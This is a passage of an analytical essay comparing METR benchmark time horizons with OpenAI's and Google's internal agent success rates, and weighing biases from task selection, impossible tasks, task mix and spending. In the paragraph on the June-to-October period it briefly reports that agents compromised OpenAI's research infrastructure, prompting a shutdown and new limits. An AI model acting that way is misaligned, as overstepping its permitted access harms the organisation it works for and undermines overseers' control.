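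The way METR chooses tasks might add a bias. Kwa writes that, like most benchmark developers, METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. This approach leaves out work on which nobody expects progress soon, so the suite may favour skills that are improving quickly. Another bias arises if a developer keeps only the tasks that the current best model failed. Some of those failures will be partly bad luck, so later models will do better on some of the tasks by luck alone, and growth will look too fast. It is safer to choose tasks without looking at any model's results.

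### What agents achieve inside OpenAI and Google

Companies now publish data on how often agents succeed at work that employees gave them. Naam uses these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmark-based charts badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes for Google's. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

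He compares these figures with estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The estimates are 33 and 41 times the internal figures, which implies benchmark-based horizons of about 8.8 and 6.2 hours.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on internal tasks | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Benchmark-based estimate | 8.8 hours | 6.2 hours |
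| Gap | 33-fold | 41-fold |
| Gap in doublings | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Equivalent delay at 3.6 months per doubling | 18 months | 19 months |

The last row assumes that real work and benchmarks improve equally fast. This assumption fits METR's history fairly well. At METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of one hour in February 2025 corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 10 to 15 minutes. By this measure, agents on OpenAI's internal tasks in autumn 2026 are roughly where the benchmark frontier was 20 months earlier.

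The companies' reports support the view that agents still fail often at real work. OpenAI estimated that its agents still failed on more than half of tasks of two to eight hours in October. Its September report had announced an automated "research intern" that can handle tasks of a few days under human direction. That direction matters, because OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. That finding is about the company's overall pace, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the nine minutes.

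Naam's comparison exaggerates the gap in at least two ways. He mentions that an expert in a field can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times define METR's scale. If the companies estimated task lengths for experts and the full factor applies, the gaps shrink from factors of 33 and 41 to about three and four, which corresponds to a delay of six or seven months. The 8.8-hour figure is also an extrapolation. Naam gives METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview as four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

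The remaining gap is probably real, since the internal work includes requests that no benchmark designer would choose. This makes the companies' usage data a better guide than METR's chart for deciding which tasks to give an agent. A constant gap matters much less for forecasts, because it shifts the level of the trend without changing its growth rate.

### Whether the gap with benchmarks is growing

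Naam also claims that the gap is widening, but the evidence for this is weaker. Google published figures for only one period, which can't show a trend, so the claim rests on OpenAI's data.

Whether the gap between METR's horizons and those implied by OpenAI's data grew depends on the success threshold. METR's best 50% horizon was about 14 times the one implied by OpenAI's data in early spring and 18 times in autumn, a change smaller than the uncertainty in a single score.

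The gap did grow at the 80% threshold. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule of thumb, that means the 80% horizon doubles every 3.7 months. The horizon should therefore have grown from 13 minutes in March to almost 50 minutes in October, but a success curve drawn through OpenAI's results for two categories of task (two to four hours and four to eight hours) gives only 16 minutes.

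Part of that shortfall arises because the curve doesn't account for impossible tasks. If a fifth of all requests are too vague for anyone to complete, even a perfect agent can't complete more than 80%, and fitting an ordinary logistic curve makes that ceiling look like slow progress. The next table repeats the calculation for different shares of impossible tasks and gives the task length at which agents would complete 80% of the possible ones.

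| Share of impossible tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

Naam allows for such tasks and says his conclusions hardly change. OpenAI also reports on shorter tasks, which give a better estimate of the 80% point than a curve through these two categories. Still, the doubling time falls from 19 months to six under a modest change of assumptions, so it is poor evidence that real-world progress is slow.

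The mix of tasks is another possible cause. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. If researchers delegated only these two tasks, and the share of monitoring requests fell from 70% to 30%, the overall success rate would drop from 63% to 41% even if the agents had not changed.

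Progress will look too fast if researchers learn which tasks agents handle well and delegate more of those, and too slow if they trust better agents with harder work. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* supports the second possibility, since users of its coding agent Codex moved to longer and more difficult tasks as the agent improved. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because tasks of equal length can still become harder.

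Naam's comparison also runs from June to October, a short and unusual period. On 20 July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with strict limits. It added further restrictions on its strongest model in August. These measures may have changed both what agents could do and what researchers asked of them.

Rising spending could bias the same data upwards. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day in October, 62% more than in September. Some of the increase paid for more tasks and some may have paid for more work on each task, so the rise in success rates may not come entirely from better models.

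OpenAI could separate these effects by keeping a random sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March, with the files and tools needed to rerun them. Giving those tasks to later agents, at the same cost per task and without human help, would measure improvement on a fixed set of real work. People would have to grade the results without knowing which agent produced them, because an automated judge may also change from one generation to the next. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge outcomes and excluded the uncertain ones.
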